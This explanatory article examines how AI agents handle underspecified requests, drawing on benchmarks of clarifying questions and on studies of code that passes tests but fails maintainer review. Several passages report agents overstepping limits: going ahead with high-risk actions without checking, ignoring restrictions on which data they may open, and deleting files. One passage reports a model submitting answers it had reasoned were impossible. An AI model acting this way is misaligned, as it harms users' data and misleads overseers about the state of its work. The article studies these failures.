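# Why AI systems struggle with unstated intentions, cultural signals and new environments without retraining

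## Background: unstated information and models whose weights stay fixed

People usually state only part of what they want when they give an AI system a task. They expect the system to work out the rest from the situation, custom or common sense, and they have never put some of it into words. Most systems in use have to fill these gaps with a model whose weights no longer change, because its developer finished training it before release.

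A user who asks an AI agent, a language model with tools for acting on a computer, to "clean up my desktop" leaves out several kinds of information. The user doesn't state the goal, which might be finding things faster or having a bare screen before a video call, or whether the agent may delete files or only move them. The user also leaves out office customs, such as filing by client rather than by date, and local facts, such as that a file named "old_final_2" is the only copy of a signed contract. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives this same request as an example of a misunderstood task, in which the assistant deletes all the files.

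### What people leave unsaid

A tacit intention is something a person wants or takes for granted but does not state. A request is underspecified when it fits several different outcomes and the person would accept only some of them. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives a very simple example, "What is the weather?" asked without naming a city. A weather tool cannot run without a place, so the gap is easy to spot. The gap is harder to spot when somebody asks for a tidy desktop, because no detail is as obviously missing.

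Gaps like these are common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators were given a complete instruction and only had to convey it through a chat window. They conveyed all of it 34% of the time. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. They then picked out the cases where a researcher had rewritten a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these 203 cases, the final question included information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked the scope (a period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer. The sample is very small, and a rewritten question suggests that the first answer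 disappointed, so the figures don't estimate how often people in general leave information out, though they are better evidence of what kinds of information people omit.

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of wishes that a request may leave unstated. The first is the person's immediate desire. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, and replying with exactly one word would be a literal reading, which considers only the stated content of the words. The second is the final goal behind the immediate desire. A programmer who reports one bug presumably wants the whole program to work. The third is what the document calls background desiderata, standards that the person might not mention even when describing their goals, such as keeping the code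 in its current programming language.

People could not spell out some of these standards even if they tried. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began *Tacit Knowing* (1962) from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. We recognize a familiar face at a glance, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi also answered the objection that teachers do pass skills on. He argued that an instruction leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by "an intelligent effort", and that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say.

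A longer prompt or a clarifying question therefore gives an AI agent only part of the missing information. The owner of the desktop can easily say whether the agent may delete files, but may recognise a tidy desktop on sight without being able to describe one.

In human conversation, listeners infer most of what a speaker leaves unstated. They do this by pragmatic inference, which means using both the words and the situation to work out what the speaker means. If Ana asks Ben whether he is coming out tonight and Ben replies "I have an early flight", Ana takes that as a no. Linguists call this kind of suggested but unstated meaning an implicature.

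### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token at each position in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the true token would have scored higher. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to do what a reader asks. Instruction tuning gives it that tendency through further training on examples of requests with good replies. OpenAI describes tuning its models on conversations in which the model plays only the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm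 adjusts the weights towards whatever scored higher. Early on, people had to supply both the good replies and the judgements. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this changed as models improved and synthetic data, which models write themselves, became a far cheaper source.

All this text and feedback carries information about what people usually want, so a trained model can often guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving different subsets out of the prompt and checking each requirement automatically. Models often met unstated requirements, but not consistently, and performance on these was more likely to degrade with a new version of the model than performance on stated ones. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the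 models of that time followed long, complicated instructions poorly.

### Why the weights stay fixed

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The weights therefore stay fixed while people use the model. A programmer can correct a coding assistant a hundred times and see the same mistake the next day, because the corrections don't change the weights.

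Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that an update requires computing infrastructure and a fresh round of evaluation and safety work. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats evaluation as a greater burden than computing. The benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals that accumulate after a model's release all refer to its exact weights, so they no longer describe the model once those weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update that teaches it a customer's habits could also weaken its refusals.

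A model whose weights stay fixed can still be new. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported in November that data from the cloud company Vercel put the half-life of a model at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Users therefore get changes mostly through replacement models, which have not learned anything from the particular office where they are put to use. There are exceptions, such as the coding company Cursor, which retrains its Composer model on users' reactions to the model's work. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours, but many users' reactions go into one shared model.

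The world keeps changing after a model is trained, and the training data never matched it exactly. Researchers call a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it encounters in use a distribution shift. *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), a newsletter from New York University's Center for Data Science, gives the example of a robot that has trained in one place for millions of steps and then encounters different lighting or an unexpectedly light object.

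A shift does not always cause a failure. Anthropic reported in 2026 that after it trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma, misbehaviour fell to zero in a different setting, where the model had tools and had to handle a dilemma by itself. Whether training carries over to a new situation has to be checked case by case, and how different the situation looks on the surface is a poor guide.

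### Adapting without new weights

A system can adapt without changing its weights. It can pick up a pattern from examples, feedback or notes in its input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three invoices with your labels will probably label a fourth the same way. The pattern is lost when the conversation ends unless the harness saves it. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it input, carries out its actions and controls what information it can keep. It may store notes between sessions, search a company's documents for relevant passages (retrieval) or let the model ask the user a question.

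Retraining means any further change to the weights, from a small fine-tuning run to a whole new model. If a note stored outside the weights turns out to be wrong or harmful, someone can delete it. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights.

Tablan and colleagues tested how much agents can improve through notes alone. Their agents handled requests from 97 simulated bank customers, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. In one condition, the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, then wrote itself a rule for next time. With Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download, the success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same agent without notes. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate reached 2.6 times the baseline.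 With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7%. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, each request was repeated unchanged, so an agent with a note of the right answer faced the same problem the note described. The gains show that notes can preserve a lesson, but they are weaker evidence that an agent can apply it to a customer with a slightly different problem.

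Continual learning is the broader aim of gaining new knowledge or skills over time while keeping the old ones. For example, a coding assistant might learn a team's naming habits in March and still write good code in every other style in June. Some researchers reserve the term for changes to the weights, while others, including Tablan and colleagues, also count saved notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares prompt-based methods with several kinds of retraining. Some changes in the world required new weights, while external aids were enough for others, so the results do not fully support either view.

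### A limit that no model size removes

Part of the trouble with unstated wishes has nothing to do with how good the model is. Suppose that 60% of the people who type a certain sentence want outcome A and 40% want outcome B. No single response pleases both groups, and nothing else that the system can see tells them apart. If the system delivers A with probability *p*, the share of people it satisfies is

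0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*.

This reaches its maximum of 60% when *p* = 1, meaning the system always delivers A. Mixing the answers in proportion to demand gives only 52%. No system that answers without asking can therefore exceed 60%, whatever its size or training. A system that reaches 60% fails the same 40% of people every time, so if the split follows a cultural line, it repeatedly fails one community. OpenAI concedes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

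Asking the user lets a model do better than the information in the request allows, but it takes time and patience. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also count needless questions on simple tasks as a fault. Coding agents face this trade-off constantly.

More information also raises the highest success rate a system can reach. Suppose half of the requests come from office computers, where 90% of people want A, and half from home computers, where only 30% do. The overall split is still 60 to 40. A system that is told which kind of computer it is on can deliver A at the office, satisfying 90% of people there, and B at home, satisfying 70%, for 80% overall. If it has this information but doesn't use it, it stays at 60%. A better model or better training could recover those 20 points, but only further information can recover the remaining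 20.

Test scores often do not separate missing information from poor reasoning. Wen and colleagues removed or blurred details in benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents, one of them running on GPT-5.4. Without the details, the agents' answers served the original question markedly less well, though their citations were about as sound as before. The drop alone proves little about the agents' reasoning, because the altered questions left out information needed to answer the original ones. How the agents handled the gaps is more informative. They often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often carried on without asking. Their searches also relied more on what the model had learned in training.

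Four questions help to tell such failures apart, whether the system is a coding agent, a robotaxi or a shopkeeper:

1. Was the information available, in the input, in the surroundings or for the price of a question? If not, the 60% ceiling applies.
2. Did the model infer it? An agent could open "old_final_2", read a signed contract, and still class the file as clutter.
3. Did the model act on it? An agent may note in its reasoning that the file looks important and delete it anyway.
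4. Did the lesson last? The owner restores the contract and explains, and next month the agent starts again from the same weights, with or without a note.

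## Coding agents that must decide when to ask a question

A coding agent can read and edit a program's files, run commands and test its own changes. Its task is often an issue, a short report that describes a bug or requests a feature. Issues leave out a lot of information. The agent can recover some of it by reading the code, but only a person knows the rest, so the agent has to ask or guess. This setting suits researchers because they can delete a known detail from a task, then run automatic tests to see whether the agent still produced the right program.

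### Issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports from Python projects that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the general problem but dropped particulars such as error messages and code snippets. Six models then worked in three settings. In the full setting, the agent received the original issue. In the hidden setting, it received only the summary and could not ask questions. In the interactive setting, it received the summary and could question a simulated user, another copy of GPT-4o that had the original issue and replied "I don't have that information" to anything the issue did not cover.

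The agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. To find out whether answers helped, the researchers had to require questions and, for Qwen 3 Coder, add a phase in which it could write only questions. All six models then solved more issues than in the hidden setting, by up to 74% in relative terms, but fewer than in the full setting. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score in the full setting, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

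These percentages compare an agent's score when it can ask questions with its score on the full issues, which is easy to confuse with the share of the loss that asking recovered. Suppose an agent solves 50% of issues when given the full text, 30% when given only a summary, and 40% when given a summary and allowed to ask. It has reached 80% of its full score but recovered only half of what it lost.

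In a separate experiment, the agent received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask a question. The experiment used three prompts of increasing strength. The table gives the share of issues on which each model decided correctly.

| Model | Told it may ask | Told to check for gaps first | Told that success depends on asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
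| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An agent that never asks scores 50%, as Qwen 3 Coder did under every prompt. Llama asked too often, questioning more than 90% of the issues that were already complete under the two stronger prompts. Even at its best, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the incomplete issues. Stronger prompts made some models better and others worse, so no single wording would have fixed the problem. Coding skill did not fix it either, since Qwen 3 Coder performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on the ordinary version of the test.

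The models also differed in what they asked. The two Sonnet models read the code first and then asked for information that was not in it, using about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, needed six questions to get about the same amount of information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug would not know. Good answers did not guarantee that a model would solve the issue. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 extracted almost exactly the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku solved 26.8%.

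### Gaps that appear during the work

A summary with no error message looks vague from the start. Many gaps in real work only show up once somebody is halfway through. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a test around gaps of this kind, which the company Scale AI published in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are software issues, and the other half ask for a database query in the language SQL. Annotators worked three to five "blockers" into each task, meaning gaps or conflicts that prevent a correct solution until somebody supplies more information. The 1,131 blockers are of three kinds:

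- Missing information (42%). A request asks for the number of "quick pit stops", and nothing defines how short a quick one is.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A request covers "countries in the Middle East", and different users would draw up different lists.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

The annotators rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number, and any whose answer was in the files. Reference models had to fail at least 95% of the time without help, and at least one of them had to succeed about 90% of the time when given all the answers. An agent could therefore get the missing information only by asking for it.

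The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the list of blockers for that task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. If it targets none of them or is too broad, the tool returns "irrelevant question". To check that the blockers emerge during the work, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks and the ask_human tool but no access to the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 63% when it had access.

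An agent can do badly by asking too little or too much, so the benchmark measures both. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker. Recall is the share of the blockers that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. Their ordinary average is 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent gains little by asking questions indiscriminately.

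The next table shows Pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts. In the "must ask" columns, the agent had the tool and had to decide when to use it.

| Model | SQL, all information | SQL, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
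| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

Part of this collapse comes from the scoring, because an agent has to resolve every blocker in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62% of the blockers in the SQL tasks. If a task has four blockers and the agent has an independent 62% chance of finding each, it finds all four in 0.62⁴, or about 15%, of attempts, and it has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. This calculation is crude, but 38% is the score the model actually got.

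The software tasks were harder for every model, and none found more than 39% of the blockers in them. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting the gap. A missing business definition in a database is a little easier to detect.

### How the models failed

The researchers used another language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs. The two GPT models asked the fewest questions, between one and two per task, and typically continued with a wrong assumption. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 Pro dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, the model used a column called economic_resilience even though the documentation stated that it did not exist in the live database. Access to ask_human changed little for these models because they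 rarely detected that anything was missing.

Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps than the GPT models. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as the other models, and sometimes reasoned that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found this in nine of the 20 runs (45%) in one category of its SQL failures, which is a small sample. The difference still matters, because a model that doesn't notice a gap needs a different remedy from one that notices it and submits an answer anyway.

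Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task and 2.7 per software task. Many of the SQL questions were too broad to get an answer. Without the tool, it often stalled before running any query, but it went ahead when it had the tool. Most of its remaining tool errors were then queries with the wrong details.

Elfeki and colleagues regard these patterns as stable traits of each model family, but another Scale AI study, *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026), gives some reason for doubt. It removed information from long office, software and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. On these, GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and gained less from each question, although closely related GPT models hardly asked in HiL-Bench. The two studies used different model versions, tasks and prompts, and how often a model asks may depend on these as much as on the company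 that made it.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is a sensible choice when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question. If the agent's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *E* minutes and a question costs *Q* minutes, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *E* > *Q*.

If a wrong guess wastes an hour and a question takes five minutes of the user's time, a coding agent should ask when its best guess is less than about 92% likely to be right (1 − 5/60). At 60%, guessing wastes 0.4 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At 95%, guessing wastes only three minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead.

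How confident an agent should be before it guesses depends heavily on how long a mistake would take to fix and how long a question would delay the work. If a wrong guess would delete a file that takes ten hours to reconstruct, a guess that is 95% likely to be right still loses 30 minutes on average, and the agent should ask. If the user is asleep and a question would hold up the work for two hours, even a guess that is 60% likely to be right is better than waiting, provided somebody can undo the result in an hour.

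The rule assumes that the answer will be correct and will settle the matter. It also assumes that the agent knows *p*, but models seem to misjudge it. An agent that believes its guess is 95% safe when it is really 60% safe will skip the question and lose 24 minutes on average instead of five. The GPT failures in HiL-Bench look like this. Models appear to be better at considering how disruptive a question is. When Pu and colleagues varied the description of the simulated user, agents asked a busy executive fewer questions than a readily available supervisor. With the executive, they also got more out of each question and accepted a higher risk of failure.

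The rule also implies that a question is worthless if every possible answer leads to the same program. *CONTRA* (2026) applies this to coding agents. The system writes programs based on different answers to a candidate question, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. It chose questions better than competing methods on all four agents tested, which ran on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The improvement came from the software around the models, with no retraining.

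### Why models guess, and training one to ask

The way developers train coding agents probably explains much of their guessing. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, an agent typically scores when its program passes the tests. If every training task is fully specified, asking a question can never raise the score, and it uses up a step. If a task accidentally omits a detail, there is usually nobody to ask during training. An agent that stops to ask then scores zero, while an agent that guesses with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. The algorithm therefore adjusts the weights towards guessing, and it does not discourage lucky guesses because they score the same as answers based on knowledge.

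Qwen 3 Coder's behaviour fits this account. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe it as following a fixed routine for SWE-bench tasks. When the user told it which files to change, it still searched for them. This evidence is circumstantial because nobody outside the company that built the model can rerun its training with incomplete tasks added.

Elfeki and colleagues tested the remedy more directly. They took Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that had blockers. One copy trained on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks. The reward had two parts:

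- During the run, each question that hit a blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earned the share of the task's blockers that it had found, or nothing if it had found none.

An agent that faces four blockers, hits three of them and asks two useless questions gets 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 points. An agent that hits all four with 50 questions gets 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4. The penalty for each useless question is still fairly small. In a task with four blockers, a question that hits one earns 0.3 points immediately and another 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would want a larger penalty.

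Precision, recall and Pass@3 all rose on 30 held-out tasks in each domain, although training did not reward solving the task. The copy trained only on SQL also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than tricks for one domain. The result supports a skill that carries over between two quite different kinds of programming, but it is weaker evidence of a general skill. The blockers in both domains followed the same rules, the same tool answered the questions, and every task contained at least three gaps, so an agent could do well by learning to always look for something to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), another method for training agents to ask, was tested on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague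 ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases.

### The scores in December 2026

Models have improved a lot on HiL-Bench since April. In early December 2026, scores on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, ranged from 4.33 for GPT-5.3 Codex to 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and Grok 4.7 scored 76.00. The margins of error are between four and five points, so the order of these top three could easily be different in another run. In April, the four models in the original study solved 75–89% of the tasks when they were given all the information. The top three models in December scored within that range even though they had to ask for missing information.

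Claude Opus 4.6 has two different scores, so the exact gain over it is uncertain, but the best score at least doubled between April and December whichever is right. The ranking appears to use Pass@3 over both domains together, because its entries for GPT-5.3 Codex (4.33) and GPT-5.4 (9.67) match the averages of their two scores in the original study. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't match. They averaged about 25% and 20% in April and now have 38.33 and 35.33. Scale Labs still gives the old figures in its commentary and does not explain the new ones. It may have rerun the two models under other conditions.

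The December scores may also overstate the models' ability somewhat. A score of 79.67 corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks, so the scores must cover the 200 tasks Scale AI has made public, and developers could have trained on these or on imitations of them. Pass@3 also ignores how many questions an agent asked, so a model could rank higher partly by asking more, and only its Ask-F1 would show this.

Larger models did not always score higher. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.81 and the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.46, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, at 65.67, scored above Claude Opus 5.5, at 59.00. Newer models did not always do better either. Claude Opus 4.8 (35.33) scored below Claude Opus 4.7 (41.67), and GPT-5.6 Sol (32.33) below GPT-5.5 (39.67). Both drops could be due to chance, but neither successor made a large gain, even though models were generally getting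 better at coding during that period. If asking came automatically with size or coding skill, scores should rise more consistently with model size and with each new version. These results and the 32B experiment suggest that training is the main cause, though developers rarely disclose whether they trained a model to ask.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in October with different tasks. The study used 48 practical computer tasks, with six incomplete versions of each, and tested five models in four harnesses over 20,160 runs. On the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 24.8% of the time and V4 Pro 19.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two best models on complete tasks, came fourth and fifth out of five.

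How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness, against 8.5–10.7% in the other three. This effect cannot be seen on a leaderboard that runs nearly every model in one harness, with a prompt stating that a knowledgeable person is available. A model that scores high there may ask far less in a product whose harness does not encourage questions.

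AM-Bench also shows that agents rarely ask about missing restrictions. When the researchers left out the goal of a task, success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, and many agents stopped to ask. When they left out the restrictions, such as which data the agent must not open, agents finished the work about as often as before, in 77.5% of runs, but none of those runs respected the missing restrictions. This standard is harsh, since no agent can obey a rule it has never seen, but the agents could have asked. Unlike a missing goal, a missing restriction doesn't stop the work or cause any visible problem. In the example of the untidy desktop, an agent might ask what "clean up" means but not whether it may delete anything.

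Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but from zero to only 3.2% when the restrictions were missing.

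### Search agents and long conversations

The same weakness appears outside coding. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that require an agent to search the web in several steps. The questions contain 463 deliberate faults, such as descriptions that fit several people or works and facts that the user has wrong. A simulated user supplies a clue if the agent asks about the right point.

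The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions when the prompt did not mention ambiguity. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of them, compared with 81.0% of unambiguous questions. A prompt that warned of possible ambiguity raised the average of ten models from 28.6% to only 33.7%, although they became much better at spotting faults in the questions. Models spotted wrong facts more easily than descriptions with several matches, presumably because only wrong facts conflict with the search results.

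Noticing a problem and asking a good question about it were separate skills here too. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but almost 95% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked about nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions got it past the obstacle.

Agents that searched and then asked a question got past an ambiguous step 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Agents probably search longest at the hardest steps, so the small difference between the last two figures doesn't prove that extra searching did harm. But an agent that finds several matching candidates has good evidence that the step is ambiguous, and the agents that searched repeatedly kept searching when they should have asked.

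*Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into requests for operating-system, database and web-service tasks. Performance fell by about 40%, and agents went ahead with high-risk actions in 70% of cases instead of checking first. Being able to ask questions helped agents in systems they could inspect, but it made results worse with web services, whose workings they could not see. The researchers attributed the worse results to the long dialogue overloading the model's input.

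An answer can also come too late to help. In the main experiment of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a simulated user volunteered the missing details one message at a time. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the whole request came at once. Putting the same fragments in a single message gave 95% of the original score, so most of the drop came from spreading them over several turns. The models' best runs were only moderately worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to offer a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to build on that solution as the real details arrived. Warning them that details would follow raised scores by about 1%.

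The drop in that experiment was about as large for large models as for small ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be larger or smaller in current models. The mechanism still matters for coding agents, because an agent that writes half of a program on a wrong assumption before asking must be able to discard that half.

### Simulated users and real ones

In all these experiments, a language model plays the user. Simulated users reply at once, never lose patience and usually know the answer. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a second model checks each reply for accuracy before the coding agent sees it. Bao and colleagues tried to make their users more lifelike by giving them five temperaments, including a hurried one and one that avoids committing to details, and found that the benefit of asking varied between them. Questions would probably be less useful with real users than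 most of these tests suggest. Relying on simulated users doesn't weaken the finding that agents overlook gaps, because they do so before any user could reply.

The gaps in these benchmarks are also artificial. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the summaries in Ambig-SWE with real issues that reviewers had marked as incomplete, and the real issues contained more code, error messages and links. Those details would give an agent more information, so the losses in Ambig-SWE are probably exaggerated. However, an obviously vague summary should be easier to recognise as incomplete, and most of the models still failed to recognise it. HiL-Bench deliberately leaves out all gaps that a developer could fill with a standard value, which are common in everyday requests. Its scores are therefore useful for comparing models but are poor estimates of how often an agent goes wrong in ordinary work.

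Data from real use are scarce and come mainly from one company. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

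A deployed agent asks questions more often when the work is harder, but that doesn't mean it asks at the right moments. Anthropic says that some of the questions may be unnecessary. The most common reason users interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which hints at what it misses. In some of those cases, the user wouldn't have had to interrupt if the agent had asked a question, though we can't tell from the figures how many.

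Users also leave many decisions to the agent without discussing them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but the agent made 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Those are too many to ask about one by one, and some of them depend on standards of good code that the user has never written down.

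## Code that passes its tests but breaks unwritten standards

Agents make most decisions about how to write a program without asking anyone, and a poor decision can produce working code that the project's owners reject. In a shared software project, a developer submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the main version. Automatic tests check whether the new code produces the right results, but not whether it duplicates existing code, follows the project's conventions or will make sense to the next person who edits it.

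### Test results compared with human review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported an early measurement of this gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. Its code passed all the human-written tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

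All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other code quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. Four changes are far too few to support a percentage, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, and the main analysis covered only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

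Maintainers' verdicts vary, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

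The gap also shows in how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR considers these estimates uncertain but is confident that the tests overstate the figure by a lot.

Unwritten standards explain only part of the gap. The reviewers rejected some changes for poor code quality, but others because they broke another part of the program or did not fix the reported problem, which means the tests had missed a bug. Tests can also reject valid changes. OpenAI points out that tests from real pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In a small check, however, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of 27 issues.

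METR does not treat its result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

### A working function that reviewers turned down

One issue in the 2025 study requested a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. This is hard because a computer may store one visible character as several codes. A family emoji, for instance, can consist of four people joined by invisible codes. If the text is a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand, the function should return the pizza for the range that starts at position 1 and ends before position 2, counting from zero.

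Claude 3.7 Sonnet's function passed all 26 tests, and METR's reviewers agreed that it did the same job as the human version. They still found that it broke several rules, none of which appeared in the issue.

| Rule | What was wrong with the change |
|---|---|
| Reuse code the project already has | The agent wrote its own routine for finding the breaks between characters and did not use the project's function for counting them |
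| Leave out needless code | The function was wordier than the human version and checked the types of its inputs redundantly |
| Supply tests with new code | Major parts had no adequate tests |
| Document new code as the project does | Key documentation was missing or below the project's standard |
| Follow the project's formatting and typing rules | The automatic style checks, or a reviewer applying the same rules, would have found faults |

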